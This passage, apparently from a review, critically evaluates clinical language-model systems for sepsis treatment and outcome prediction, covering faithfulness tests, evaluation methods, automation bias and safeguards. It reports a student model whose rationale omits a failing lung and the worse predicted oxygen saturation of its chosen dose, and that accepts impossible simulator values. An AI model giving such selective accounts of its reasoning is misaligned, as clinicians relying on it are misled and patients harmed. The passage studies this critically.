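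Shin and Kim ran a similar deletion test on GLoC-EHR and found that the deletion had no detectable effect on its answers. The student receives each record in two forms, as a general summary and as single events. They took 2,062 cases in which the student had cited at least one of these events, hid the cited events, and had it respond again. For comparison, they hid the same number of uncited events that were about equally rare among patients.

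| After hiding | Cited events | Uncited events |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden findings that the new rationale still cites | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Average change in the probability of "yes" | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Answers that changed | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The difference in the first row is small but statistically clear (95% interval 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points). The answers changed about as much in both conditions, and the difference in AUROC was −0.003 (interval −0.009 to 0.002). An apparent effect on readmission in the first 500 cases disappeared when Shin and Kim tested 1,000 more, as planned in advance.

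TRIAGE lost the measurements altogether in its test, while GLoC-EHR still had the general summary, which covers the same events, so the results don't show that TRIAGE is faithful and GLoC-EHR isn't. The summary would explain why the GLoC-EHR student still cited 86% of the findings supposedly hidden from it. A closer equivalent of the TRIAGE test would remove the events from the record before the encoder reads it, so that they disappear from both forms.

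Faithfulness can also be tested by giving the model only its stated evidence. When GLoC-EHR answered from its own list of findings, without access to the record, its average AUROC over the three tasks was 0.76, compared with 0.87 for a full response. The list therefore contains much, but not all, of what the model needs. A version trained without rewards for evidence reached 0.71, although it had never been trained to answer from a list.

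Wu and colleagues report no faithfulness test for SepsisAgent. A simple test would be to change a single value in a patient's record, such as creatinine from 0.9 to 3.0, and check whether the analysis mentions the change and whether the fluid level changes.

### One SepsisAgent patient, read line by line

Average scores can hide errors that a doctor would notice at once, so some complete outputs are worth reading. Wu and colleagues print one long example, the case of the 76-year-old man, with some middle steps left out. They use it to illustrate the system's reasoning and don't discuss any errors in it, so the interpretation below is not theirs.

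The student's first analysis leaves out the man's arterial oxygen pressure of 107 mmHg on pure oxygen, a PaO2/FiO2 ratio of 107, which points to badly failing lungs. Its statement that there is "no evidence of multi-organ failure" may be literally true, because the other recorded values show no second failing organ. But a reader would hardly guess from it that even one organ was failing.

The oxygen figures could also be a charting artefact. An arterial oxygen pressure of 107 normally goes with a saturation of about 98%, but the recorded saturation is 91%. The values probably come from different moments within the same time step, and staff may have given pure oxygen only briefly, such as while moving him. Even so, a careful analyst would have pointed out the low ratio and asked whether it was real.

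Before choosing, the student asked the simulator to predict the man's state four hours later under three fluid levels. The last column shows the state the system reported after the student prescribed the very high level.

| | At admission | Low fluid (predicted) | Medium fluid (predicted) | Very high fluid (predicted) | Very high fluid (after prescribing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (mmHg) | 70 | 70 | 81 | 83 | 77 |
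| Heart rate (per minute) | 64 | 51 | 61 | 82 | 54 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Platelets (thousand/µL) | 151 | 59 | 220 | 181 | 131 |
| Urine (mL in 4 hours) | 600 | 56 | 1,719 | 679 | 701 |
| Oxygen saturation | 91.2% | 99.5% | 91.3% | 90.2% | 91.2% |

Several of these predictions make no medical sense. A low level of fluid wouldn't cut a patient's platelets by more than half in four hours, and a medium level wouldn't produce 30 times as much urine as a low one. The state in the last column also includes the negative liver enzyme value mentioned earlier. The student's output mentions none of these problems. The student chose the very high level because that option had the best lactate and MAP and good urine output. It left out the predicted oxygen saturation, which was worst with the treatment it chose.

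The last two columns should be the same, because the patient, the starting state and the treatment are the same. Wu and colleagues describe the simulator as returning its average prediction, which shouldn't vary between runs. Yet the heart rate is 82 in one column and 54 in the other. Random noise is apparently getting into the predictions, and the student uses it as if it were information. In the first prediction, lactate was 1.0 mmol/L lower with very high fluid than with low fluid, but the difference was only half as large after the prescription. A developer could run each option 20 times and give the student the average and the spread. The system should also reject impossible values before they reach the student.

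At hour 52, after another very high dose of fluid, the simulated environment returns a message that the man is well enough to leave intensive care. This message is not evidence of what the treatment would have done to the real man.

A single published example can't show how often such errors occur or whether they come from the teacher model. To estimate the error rate, clinicians could check 50 randomly chosen outputs against a fixed list of questions, such as whether the analysis covers every failing organ and whether it treats any impossible value as valid.

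### What clinicians' ratings measure

Jang and colleagues had two clinicians rate 120 rationales, four for each of 30 patients, 10 of whom had died. The clinicians didn't know the outcomes. They scored each rationale from 1 to 5 for consistency with the model's prediction, medical correctness and helpfulness.

| Source of the rationale | Consistency | Correctness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
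| GPT-5.1 without extra training | 4.72 | 4.60 | 4.73 | 4.68 |
| TRIAGE | 4.55 | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.48 |
| One-sided version of TRIAGE | 4.43 | 4.32 | 3.93 | 4.23 |
| Influential measurements of a specialised network, listed as text | 3.28 | 3.43 | 2.48 | 3.07 |

The clinicians rated GPT-5.1 highest even though TRIAGE predicts deaths better. A well-written explanation can accompany a poor prediction, and the clinicians couldn't tell when this happened because they didn't know which patients had died. High ratings therefore can't replace a test of the predictions.

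The clinicians also disagreed about the quality of the rationales. Jang and colleagues report agreement of 0.61 for helpfulness, 0.35 for consistency and only 0.11 for correctness. Agreement on correctness is 0.59 on a measure less sensitive to large numbers of top scores. One clinician's scores averaged 3.72 across all the rationales, and the other's averaged 4.51. The 0.11 figure makes the difference between 4.60 and 4.35 hard to rely on, though it doesn't prove that the clinicians held opposite views of the medicine.

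The preference for two-sided rationales is better supported. Both clinicians rated them more helpful than one-sided ones, by 0.93 and 0.30 points, although the second difference could be due to chance.

The instructions define "helpfulness" as how much a rationale aids the prediction "toward the correct diagnosis". That is hard to judge without knowing the outcome, so the clinicians were probably rating how useful the text seemed.

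Using language models as judges allowed a much larger comparison, of 1,000 cases. The judges used Jang and colleagues' adaptation of a rubric for the clinical reasoning in doctors' and medical students' admission notes. TRIAGE averaged 7.7 out of 10, against 6.7 for the specialised network's influential measurements, interpreted by GPT-5.1. The rubric gives up to two points for discussing evidence against the main conclusion. TRIAGE has learned to include this discussion, so part of its lead may reflect the format.

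A hospital repeating the study should use more than two clinicians and have them mark each wrong sentence. Clinicians who disagree about a sentence can then discuss it and decide whether it is wrong.

### Estimating the value of a treatment policy from old records

No patient has been treated according to SepsisAgent's treatment recommendations, so Wu and colleagues use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how patients would have fared under one treatment policy from the records of patients treated under another. The basic idea is to give more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done.

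For patient i at time t, let s be the patient's state and a the treatment the doctor gave. The doctors choose a with probability π_b(a | s), estimated from the records, and the new policy would choose it with probability π_e(a | s). The patient's weight is the product of the ratios over the whole stay:

ρᵢ = ∏ₜ π_e(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / π_b(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Gᵢ is the patient's return, the total of all rewards, which is high for survivors and low for patients who died. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) then takes a weighted average:

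V_WIS = Σᵢ ρᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ ρᵢ

Suppose doctors give a low fluid level to 40% of patients in a certain state, and the new policy would do so 60% of the time. For a patient who received it, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. SepsisAgent's patients have about 12 decisions each, and the ratios for each patient are multiplied together. A patient with twelve ratios of 1.5 gets a weight of about 130, while a patient with twelve ratios of 0.5 gets 0.00024, so the first counts more than 500,000 times as much as the second.

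A few patients can therefore dominate the result. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients the data are worth:

n_eff = (Σᵢ ρᵢ)² / Σᵢ ρᵢ²

If the importance ratio at each decision is randomly either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability, 725 stays of 12 decisions each have an effective sample size of only about 50. If a third of patients die, and the return is 15 for survival and −15 for death, the margin of error for the average return is about plus or minus 4 points. Wu and colleagues tested SepsisAgent on 725 stays but report neither an effective sample size nor confidence intervals.

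The probabilities are another source of error. If the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices are off by 10% in the same direction at every step, a patient's weight is wrong by a factor of about 3 after 12 steps. A language model also normally names one treatment instead of giving probabilities for all 25. If that answer is read as a π_e of 1 for the named treatment and 0 for the others, a single disagreement with the doctor reduces a patient's weight to zero. If the student agreed with the doctor half the time, only one stay in 4,096 would still have a nonzero weight after 12 steps. Developers therefore have to give the other treatments some probability, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how they did this.

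They also report two related estimates. The doubly robust estimate (DR) combines the weights with a model that predicts returns, so accuracy in one can make up for errors in the other. WPDIS applies the weights at each decision instead of once per stay. The table gives some of their results. WD3QNE is an earlier sepsis system without a language model, and o3 is an OpenAI model that received SepsisAgent's simulator and guideline rules but no further training.

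| Policy | DR | WIS | WPDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 |
| WD3QNE | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 |
| o3 with simulator and rules | 9.46 | 10.27 | 22.95 |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

SepsisAgent has the highest DR and WPDIS, but its lead in WPDIS is tiny, and WD3QNE has a higher WIS. If the margin of error is several points, these differences would be little evidence that either one is better.

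The doctors' row is a useful check because every ratio is 1 when the policy under test is the doctors' own, so all three methods should give roughly the patients' average return. DR and WIS nearly agree, but WPDIS is twice as high, probably because the published formula averages at each step only over patients who are still being treated. Suppose two patients both survive and earn 15 points, one after a single step and the other after two. Their average return is 15, but the formula gives 7.5 for the first step and 15 for the second, a total of 22.5. The WPDIS column therefore can't be read as an average return when stays differ in length.

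The other two columns can be converted into death rates. Of all the patients, 33.1% died within 90 days. With 15 points for survival and −15 for death, as in SepsisAgent's training, the average return would be 15 × (0.669 − 0.331) = 5.1. This is close to the doctors' 5.06 and 5.27, so the evaluation probably used the same rewards. If the smaller rewards are ignored, SepsisAgent's DR of 10.01 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, and its WIS of 11.14 to 13%.

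If the estimates were right, SepsisAgent would cut deaths by about half or more just by adjusting fluids and vasopressors. Large randomised trials comparing more and less fluid in septic shock haven't found effects anywhere near that size. By the same estimates, even Qwen3-4B before training, which broke the guidelines in 22% of its choices, would lower the death rate to about 25%. Of the 14 automated policies Wu and colleagues tested, 13 scored better than the doctors on DR and 13 on WIS. It is more likely that the method overrates new policies than that nearly all of them outperform the doctors.

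Missing information about the patients could produce such a bias. If doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look sicker than their records show, the evaluation favours a policy that withholds the drug, and adding more patients wouldn't remove this bias.

A developer can test the evaluation method by running it on policies that should do badly, such as picking treatments at random or never giving any. If these also score better than the doctors, the estimates are useless for deciding whether a system is safe. Reporting the effective sample size and confidence intervals would take little extra work.

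The safety figures are simpler but narrower. Wu and colleagues count a choice as unsafe if it gives no vasopressor and little or no fluid when the patient's MAP is below 55, or a very high vasopressor dose when MAP is above 95. SepsisAgent made such choices 0.22% of the time and the doctors 0.54%. But too much fluid never counts as unsafe, so the 76-year-old man could have received the highest fluid level at every step without adding to the total.

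### Testing at other hospitals

Wu and colleagues also evaluated SepsisAgent on 2,862 stays from MIMIC-III, which they call "out-of-distribution". Its DR was 10.08 and its WIS was 11.50, compared with 5.90 and 5.77 for the doctors. These values are almost the same as before and have the same weaknesses.

MIMIC-III comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. It covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV begins in 2008, so some patients may appear in both. Wu and colleagues don't describe removing the overlap, although a version of MIMIC-III limited to patients who aren't in MIMIC-IV exists for this purpose. Even with that version, the test would show only whether the system works on older records from the hospital that supplied its training data.

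TRIAGE uses five data collections, but Jang and colleagues trained and tested a separate student on each. The eICU collection covers 208 hospitals, and they divided its patients at random, so most hospitals probably contributed to both training and testing. With the same data, they could have better tested how the student performs at new hospitals by holding back 40 whole hospitals.

Shin and Kim did test GLoC-EHR elsewhere without retraining it. They used EHRSHOT, a research collection from Stanford.

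| AUROC | MIMIC-IV | EHRSHOT |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.946 | 0.924 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.847 | 0.759 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.804 | 0.629 |

Predictions of death held up well, but predictions of length of stay and readmission got much worse, probably because both depend more on how a hospital operates. The version of GLoC-EHR that answers without giving reasons got worse by about as much, so the reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause of the decline. The student also gave no answer in 2.6% of cases, which the table leaves out.

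The model's probabilities were less accurate than its rankings. The average predicted chance of a long stay was 57%, but only 31% of patients had one. A hospital can correct this error by adjusting the scores to the outcomes of its own earlier patients, as Shin and Kim plan to do, but this won't improve the ranking.

Differences in record-keeping can look like differences between patients. EHRSHOT often stores one hospital stay as several consecutive visits. After Shin and Kim merged these visits, 24% of admissions were followed by a readmission. Without merging, the figure would have been 39%, because transfers within the hospital would have counted as readmissions. A hospital testing someone else's model should check such definitions before attributing poor results to the model.

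### Smaller groups of patients

A good average can hide poor results for some patients. Pulse oximeters, for example, are more likely to overestimate oxygen saturation in people with darker skin, so a student that relies on saturation could miss more of their lung problems. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues report results by age, sex or ethnicity. In TRIAGE's versions of MIMIC-IV and eICU, the student doesn't receive the patient's age or sex, so a tester would have to recover them from the original databases.

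Existing test sets are often too small to measure the student's detection rate within a group of patients. A P12 test set has about 1,200 patients, of whom about 170 died. A group that makes up 10% of patients would have about 17 deaths. If the student flagged 12 of these, its detection rate would be 71%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 90%. To measure a rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs around 80 deaths in the group, which would take about 570 patients at P12's death rate.

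The written reasons also need to be evaluated by patient group, because a student model might predict deaths equally well for men and women but invent more findings for one of them. Patients with few measurements need a separate check too, since the student has less data to work from and may be more likely to guess.

### Running silently on live patients

Past records are tidier than live data. Research databases usually file a blood test under the time the nurse took the sample, not the time the result arrived. If the nurse took the sample at 3:50 and the result came at 4:35, a model tested on past records could use the result at 4:00, before it was available on the ward. Live data also contain late corrections and gaps when a monitor loses its connection.

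In a silent trial, the smaller model runs on current patients, but staff don't see its output. Researchers fix the model version and the passing score in advance, then compare the model's predictions with what happens. Hiding the predictions keeps them from affecting the outcomes used to judge the model. If staff saw a correct warning and treated the patient earlier, the patient might survive, and the warning would then look like a false alarm.

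A unit with 1,000 admissions a year and P12's death rate would record 80 deaths in about seven months. Recording that many in a group that makes up 10% of its patients would take almost six years, so several hospitals would have to take part. During the trial, clinicians could check a random sample of rationales each week and count how many warnings staff would have received per shift.

Shin and Kim state that GLoC-EHR would need prospective validation, recalibration and evaluation across patient subgroups before clinical use. The same requirements apply to TRIAGE and SepsisAgent, neither of which has been tested in a published prospective trial.

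For SepsisAgent, a silent trial could show how often its recommendations differ from the doctors' decisions, and experts could review the largest differences while the cases are still recent. Only a trial that randomly assigns patients or hospitals to treatment with or without the system can measure whether its advice helps more patients survive.

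## Over-trust in clinical use and how to limit it

SepsisAgent's student model chooses treatments based partly on a simulator's predictions, and a doctor using the system would choose based partly on the student's advice. A false prediction can therefore harm a patient if the student follows it and the doctor follows the student. Wu and colleagues tested how models use the simulator. None of the papers on SepsisAgent, TRIAGE and GLoC-EHR had doctors make decisions with the model's advice, so the evidence on doctors comes from other systems.

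### Relying too much on the simulator

Wu and colleagues gave three general-purpose models access to their simulator, the clinical world model. The models tended to pick whatever raised MAP fastest in the simulator's predictions, even where a large dose could do harm later. In a sample of 241 patient episodes, o3 overdosed in 7.1%, Gemini-3-Flash in 7.8% and GPT-4.1-mini in 10.3%. The trained SepsisAgent overdosed in 0.8% (two episodes). Four people trained in emergency medicine checked the failures.

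The simulator didn't cause most of this overdosing. Wu and colleagues also report what share of individual treatment choices were overdoses across 725 episodes.

| Model | No simulator | Simulator | Simulator and guideline rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.18% | 2.87% | 1.60% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.58% | 2.60% | 1.16% |
| o3 | 1.57% | 1.72% | 0.24% |

Access to the simulator made overdosing more common in all three models, but only GPT-4.1-mini's increase was sizeable. Adding a few guideline rules to the prompt then reduced overdosing by more than the simulator had increased it. Without the rules, the simulator also raised Gemini-3-Flash's rate of extreme underdosing from 1.19% to 1.90%.

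The gap between two episodes and about 17 (for o3) is too large to be chance, so a small model can evidently learn to use the simulator without prescribing these extreme doses. This doesn't show that it can tell good predictions from bad ones, because SepsisAgent trained in the same simulator and may have learned its errors. The student also accepted a negative liver enzyme value, which is impossible, and this suggests that it still relies on predictions without checking them.

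The comparison may also have been uneven. SepsisAgent's prompt contains the guideline rules, but it isn't clear whether the other models had them in the 241 episodes. With the rules, o3 made only about 20 overdosing choices in all 725 episodes (0.24% of some 8,400 decisions). A random sample of 241 episodes should contain about seven of these, too few to account for 17 failures. So either o3 didn't have the rules in this comparison or the sample wasn't random.

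"Overdosing" here also covers only very high vasopressor doses at a MAP above 95. The experts checked failures already identified, so they may never have seen an episode where a model gave far too much fluid.

A better test would be to tamper with the simulator. Researchers could add 15 mmHg to the predicted MAP after every very high dose and see whether the student starts to prescribe such doses. They could also pair a student with a simulator it wasn't trained with. Wu and colleagues have already trained versions of SepsisAgent with four different simulators, so this swap would need no new training.

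### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias, run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

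Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations altered to include errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

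Advice can also do harm without planted errors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 American clinicians. Among those who answered first and then saw the model's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8% of the total. On average, clinicians scored higher with the model (82% to 85%) than with conventional resources (75%).

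Experience only partly protects against over-trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably made readers less careful.

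The closest evidence to SepsisAgent comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a mock intensive care unit in London, 38 intensive-care doctors each examined six simulated sepsis patients. They chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six dangerously high or low. The doctors also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

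The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. These results are much better than those with written cases, but the conditions were favourable. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients. They had also committed to a dose before seeing the advice.

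Even so, 17% of the unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. A nurse, played by a researcher, then tried to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation, and two junior doctors let it proceed. On a ward, a student model's advice will also reach a team, and a colleague who has read its confident explanation may argue for it.

A doctor can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured this as

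influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans to give noradrenaline at 0.20 µg/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.40 and settles on 0.25, the dose has moved 0.05 across a gap of 0.20, so the influence is 0.25. By this measure, unsafe advice didn't influence doctors significantly less than safe advice did. Because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, a given influence moved the dose more. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors whose doses moved most also tended to ask for senior help, which would often have corrected the dose.

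*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, compared doctors' notes on patients who had and hadn't used a chatbot before the consultation. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart (P = 0.81), and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. This suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but such a comparison could easily miss a few doctors who accepted a serious error.

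### Whether written reasons help doctors catch errors

A student model that gives reasons for its recommended dose should in theory be safer than one that gives only the dose, because a doctor can notice a bad reason. The evidence is mixed, and the effect of the explanations depends on whether the advice is right.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) has the best result for written reasoning. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work on 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

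| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Doctors followed correct advice | Doctors followed wrong advice | Accuracy compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

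Doctors were most accurate when they saw step-by-step reasoning, because they followed correct advice more often and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned. They followed wrong advice about as often as with a bare diagnosis, so the table does not fully support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors to identify errors. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. GPT-4 was wrong about only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so the figures for wrong advice depend heavily on which cases those were.

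An older experiment tested explanations that should have exposed the error. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the accompanying predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The explanations were heatmaps of the chest X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that highlighted low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia.

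The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the heatmap and by 9.1 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heatmaps take some skill to interpret, so a sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is 84" might have worked better. But a language model trained on biased records is more likely to give a plausible medical reason instead, as SepsisAgent's teacher has to when it justifies a doctor's unexplained decision.

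Doctors may also not read the explanation when they most need it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), from the same London team, reports where 19 of the intensive-care doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704), but almost all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. They looked at each of the four explanations 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not match how much they had looked at it, which is another reason not to treat high ratings of TRIAGE's rationales as evidence of safer decisions.

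The most worrying result concerns wrong answers that cited sources seem to support. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a dermatology assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors answered each of 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

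| Doctor's view of the sources | Doctor wrong, assistant right: doctor switched | Doctor right, assistant wrong: doctor held firm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When doctors thought a source supported the assistant's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, so the table doesn't prove that they caused the switch. Those questions may have been harder, or doctors already persuaded by the assistant may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the assistant cited real documents, much as a student model's rationale would quote real measurements from the patient's record.

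Overall, written reasons seem to make doctors more willing to accept good advice, but there is little evidence that they help doctors reject bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it found directly tested whether fluent text worsens automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found some studies in which explanations helped clinicians rely on advice more selectively. It also links over-reliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure, which is common in intensive care.

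### Showing the evidence and where it comes from

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. Presenting evidence for and against a prediction, as in TRIAGE, is mainly a remedy of the first kind.

Nobody has shown that this format, in which Jang and colleagues give each of two outcomes its own argument and add no written verdict, helps doctors catch a wrong prediction. Doctors in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed wrong advice most often when they received a list of possibilities, which is a reason for caution. That list was different, though, because it ranked five diagnoses by likelihood and gave a short reason for each. A list of five may also look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.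 This can't happen when the only outcomes are death and survival, but it can when the options are treatments, since arguments for "more fluid" and "more noradrenaline" may distract a doctor from an untreated source of infection.

Researchers could test whether the format of the rationale affects over-trust by showing doctors the same patients with a risk score alone, a score and a one-sided rationale, or a score and a two-sided rationale. A third of the scores should be badly wrong, and the main outcome should be how often doctors follow them.

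Links from each statement to the underlying measurement are easier to justify, because they let a doctor find an invented value in seconds. The link should show when staff took the measurement and whether the system carried it forward from an earlier time. But a link proves only that a value exists. For the hypothetical 68-year-old woman, "MAP is 67, at target" would link to a correct reading but omit the noradrenaline that maintains it. A link that opens a small chart of MAP and the drug dose would be safer, because the doctor would see both. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that, without that context, a correct source behind a wrong conclusion could do more harm than no source.

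### Withholding advice and signalling doubt

A student could also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong, but this requires a usable measure of uncertainty. TRIAGE's risk scores are fairly well calibrated after reinforcement learning, but SepsisAgent outputs only a treatment. Its simulator estimates the uncertainty of each predicted value but passes only the average prediction to the student. A developer could withhold advice when the uncertainty is large, when repeated runs of the student disagree, or when the lactate value is many hours old.

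Fewer wrong recommendations may not mean fewer harmed patients. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are dangerous and doctors stop 80% of these, so 10 get through. The developer then makes the system withhold its 200 least certain recommendations, which include 30 of the dangerous ones, leaving 20 among the other 800. If doctors trust the system more as a result and stop only half of those 20, 10 still get through. A hospital therefore has to measure how doctors respond to the remaining recommendations as well as how accurate they are.

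Showing a warning beside doubtful advice is a milder option, with some trial evidence to support it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the mean score from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

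The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the lights. The lights may also work less well in ordinary use. In the trial, the researchers added the errors to ChatGPT's text, so there was no reason for the rating models to make the same ones. But if a student model misreads a table in which old laboratory values look new, three other models given the same table could make the same mistake and turn the light green. At least one check should come from something other than a language model, such as a program that reads the original measurements.

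### Asking for the doctor's view first

Doctors who record their own dose before seeing the student model's can compare the two. The doctors in the London study did this and stopped most of the unsafe advice. But the study had no group that saw the advice first, so it's unclear how much the order contributed.

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to see the model's analysis before or after making their own assessment. Overall scores were similar, but for the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The model alone scored at least as well as the clinicians using it, so being led by it usually helped. But nobody knows whether SepsisAgent's doses are better than doctors' doses. Until a trial shows that they are, it makes more sense to protect the doctor's independent judgement.

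The doctor's answer can also influence the model. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model went first and in 48% when it had already received the clinician's answer. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. The hospital's software should therefore store the doctor's dose but not pass it to the student until the student has produced its own.

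Recording a dose every four hours for every patient would be tedious, and doctors might start entering any dose to get past the screen. A hospital could limit the requirement to decisions that start a vasopressor or change a treatment by more than one level. Intensive-care doctors often set a blood pressure target and leave the exact dose to the nurse, as Festor and colleagues point out, so the form may need to ask for a target instead.

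### Dose limits that the model can't override

A separate program can check each recommendation before anyone sees it. One line of code that rejects very high vasopressor doses when MAP is above 95 would have blocked every overdose that Wu and colleagues counted across all four models. Such a rule requires fewer resources than reinforcement learning and is much easier to verify.

The program should use the latest monitor readings, because four-hour averages can hide a dangerous fall in MAP. It also needs a limit on the running total of fluid, set lower for patients with poor oxygen levels. This limit would have sent the 76-year-old man's case to a doctor much sooner, even though no single dose would have looked impossible. Clinicians would have to choose the thresholds.

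Dose limits can also do harm, because some patients need very large doses and a program that silently reduces them could leave a patient in shock. When a recommendation exceeds a limit, the system should withhold it and state the reason, and the doctor should still be able to prescribe the same dose after a second person has checked it. Limits also can't catch a moderate dose of the wrong drug, so they don't replace the doctor's review.

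### Monitoring and changes in guidelines

Once a system is in use, the simplest thing to monitor is how often doctors reject its advice, but the rate is hard to interpret. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are unsafe and doctors behave as they did in London. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would reject about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 276 of the 950 safe ones, so only 13% of the rejected recommendations would be unsafe. A falling rejection rate could mean that the advice has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it.

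Hospitals could measure over-trust by storing the doctor's first dose, the recommendation and the final dose, then calculating how much each recommendation influenced the doctor. Each month, clinicians who haven't seen the final decisions could judge a random sample of recommendations. If doctors' doses move as far towards the poor recommendations as towards the good ones, the hospital has a problem even if no patient has been harmed. Regular sessions with mannequins could also test whether doctors follow deliberately wrong advice, which nobody should use in the care of real patients.

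Guidelines also change. SepsisAgent's rules shaped its training texts, reward and prompt, so updating only the prompt would give the student model instructions that conflict with its training.

When a new guideline appears, a hospital can start by changing the external dose limits and switching off advice on the affected decision. The developer can then test a new prompt on a few dozen cases in which the old and new rules lead to different treatments. If the prompt is not enough and the student needs retraining, the new version has to pass the same tests as the first, because retraining on one rule may change its behaviour elsewhere.

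### Clinical use and regulation

None of the papers on SepsisAgent, TRIAGE and GLoC-EHR reports any use in the care of current patients. Wu and colleagues state that SepsisAgent is "not intended for direct clinical deployment". A hospital could still be trying out a similar system without publishing anything about it. Some hospitals do use conventional sepsis predictors, which give a warning or a risk score without written reasoning.

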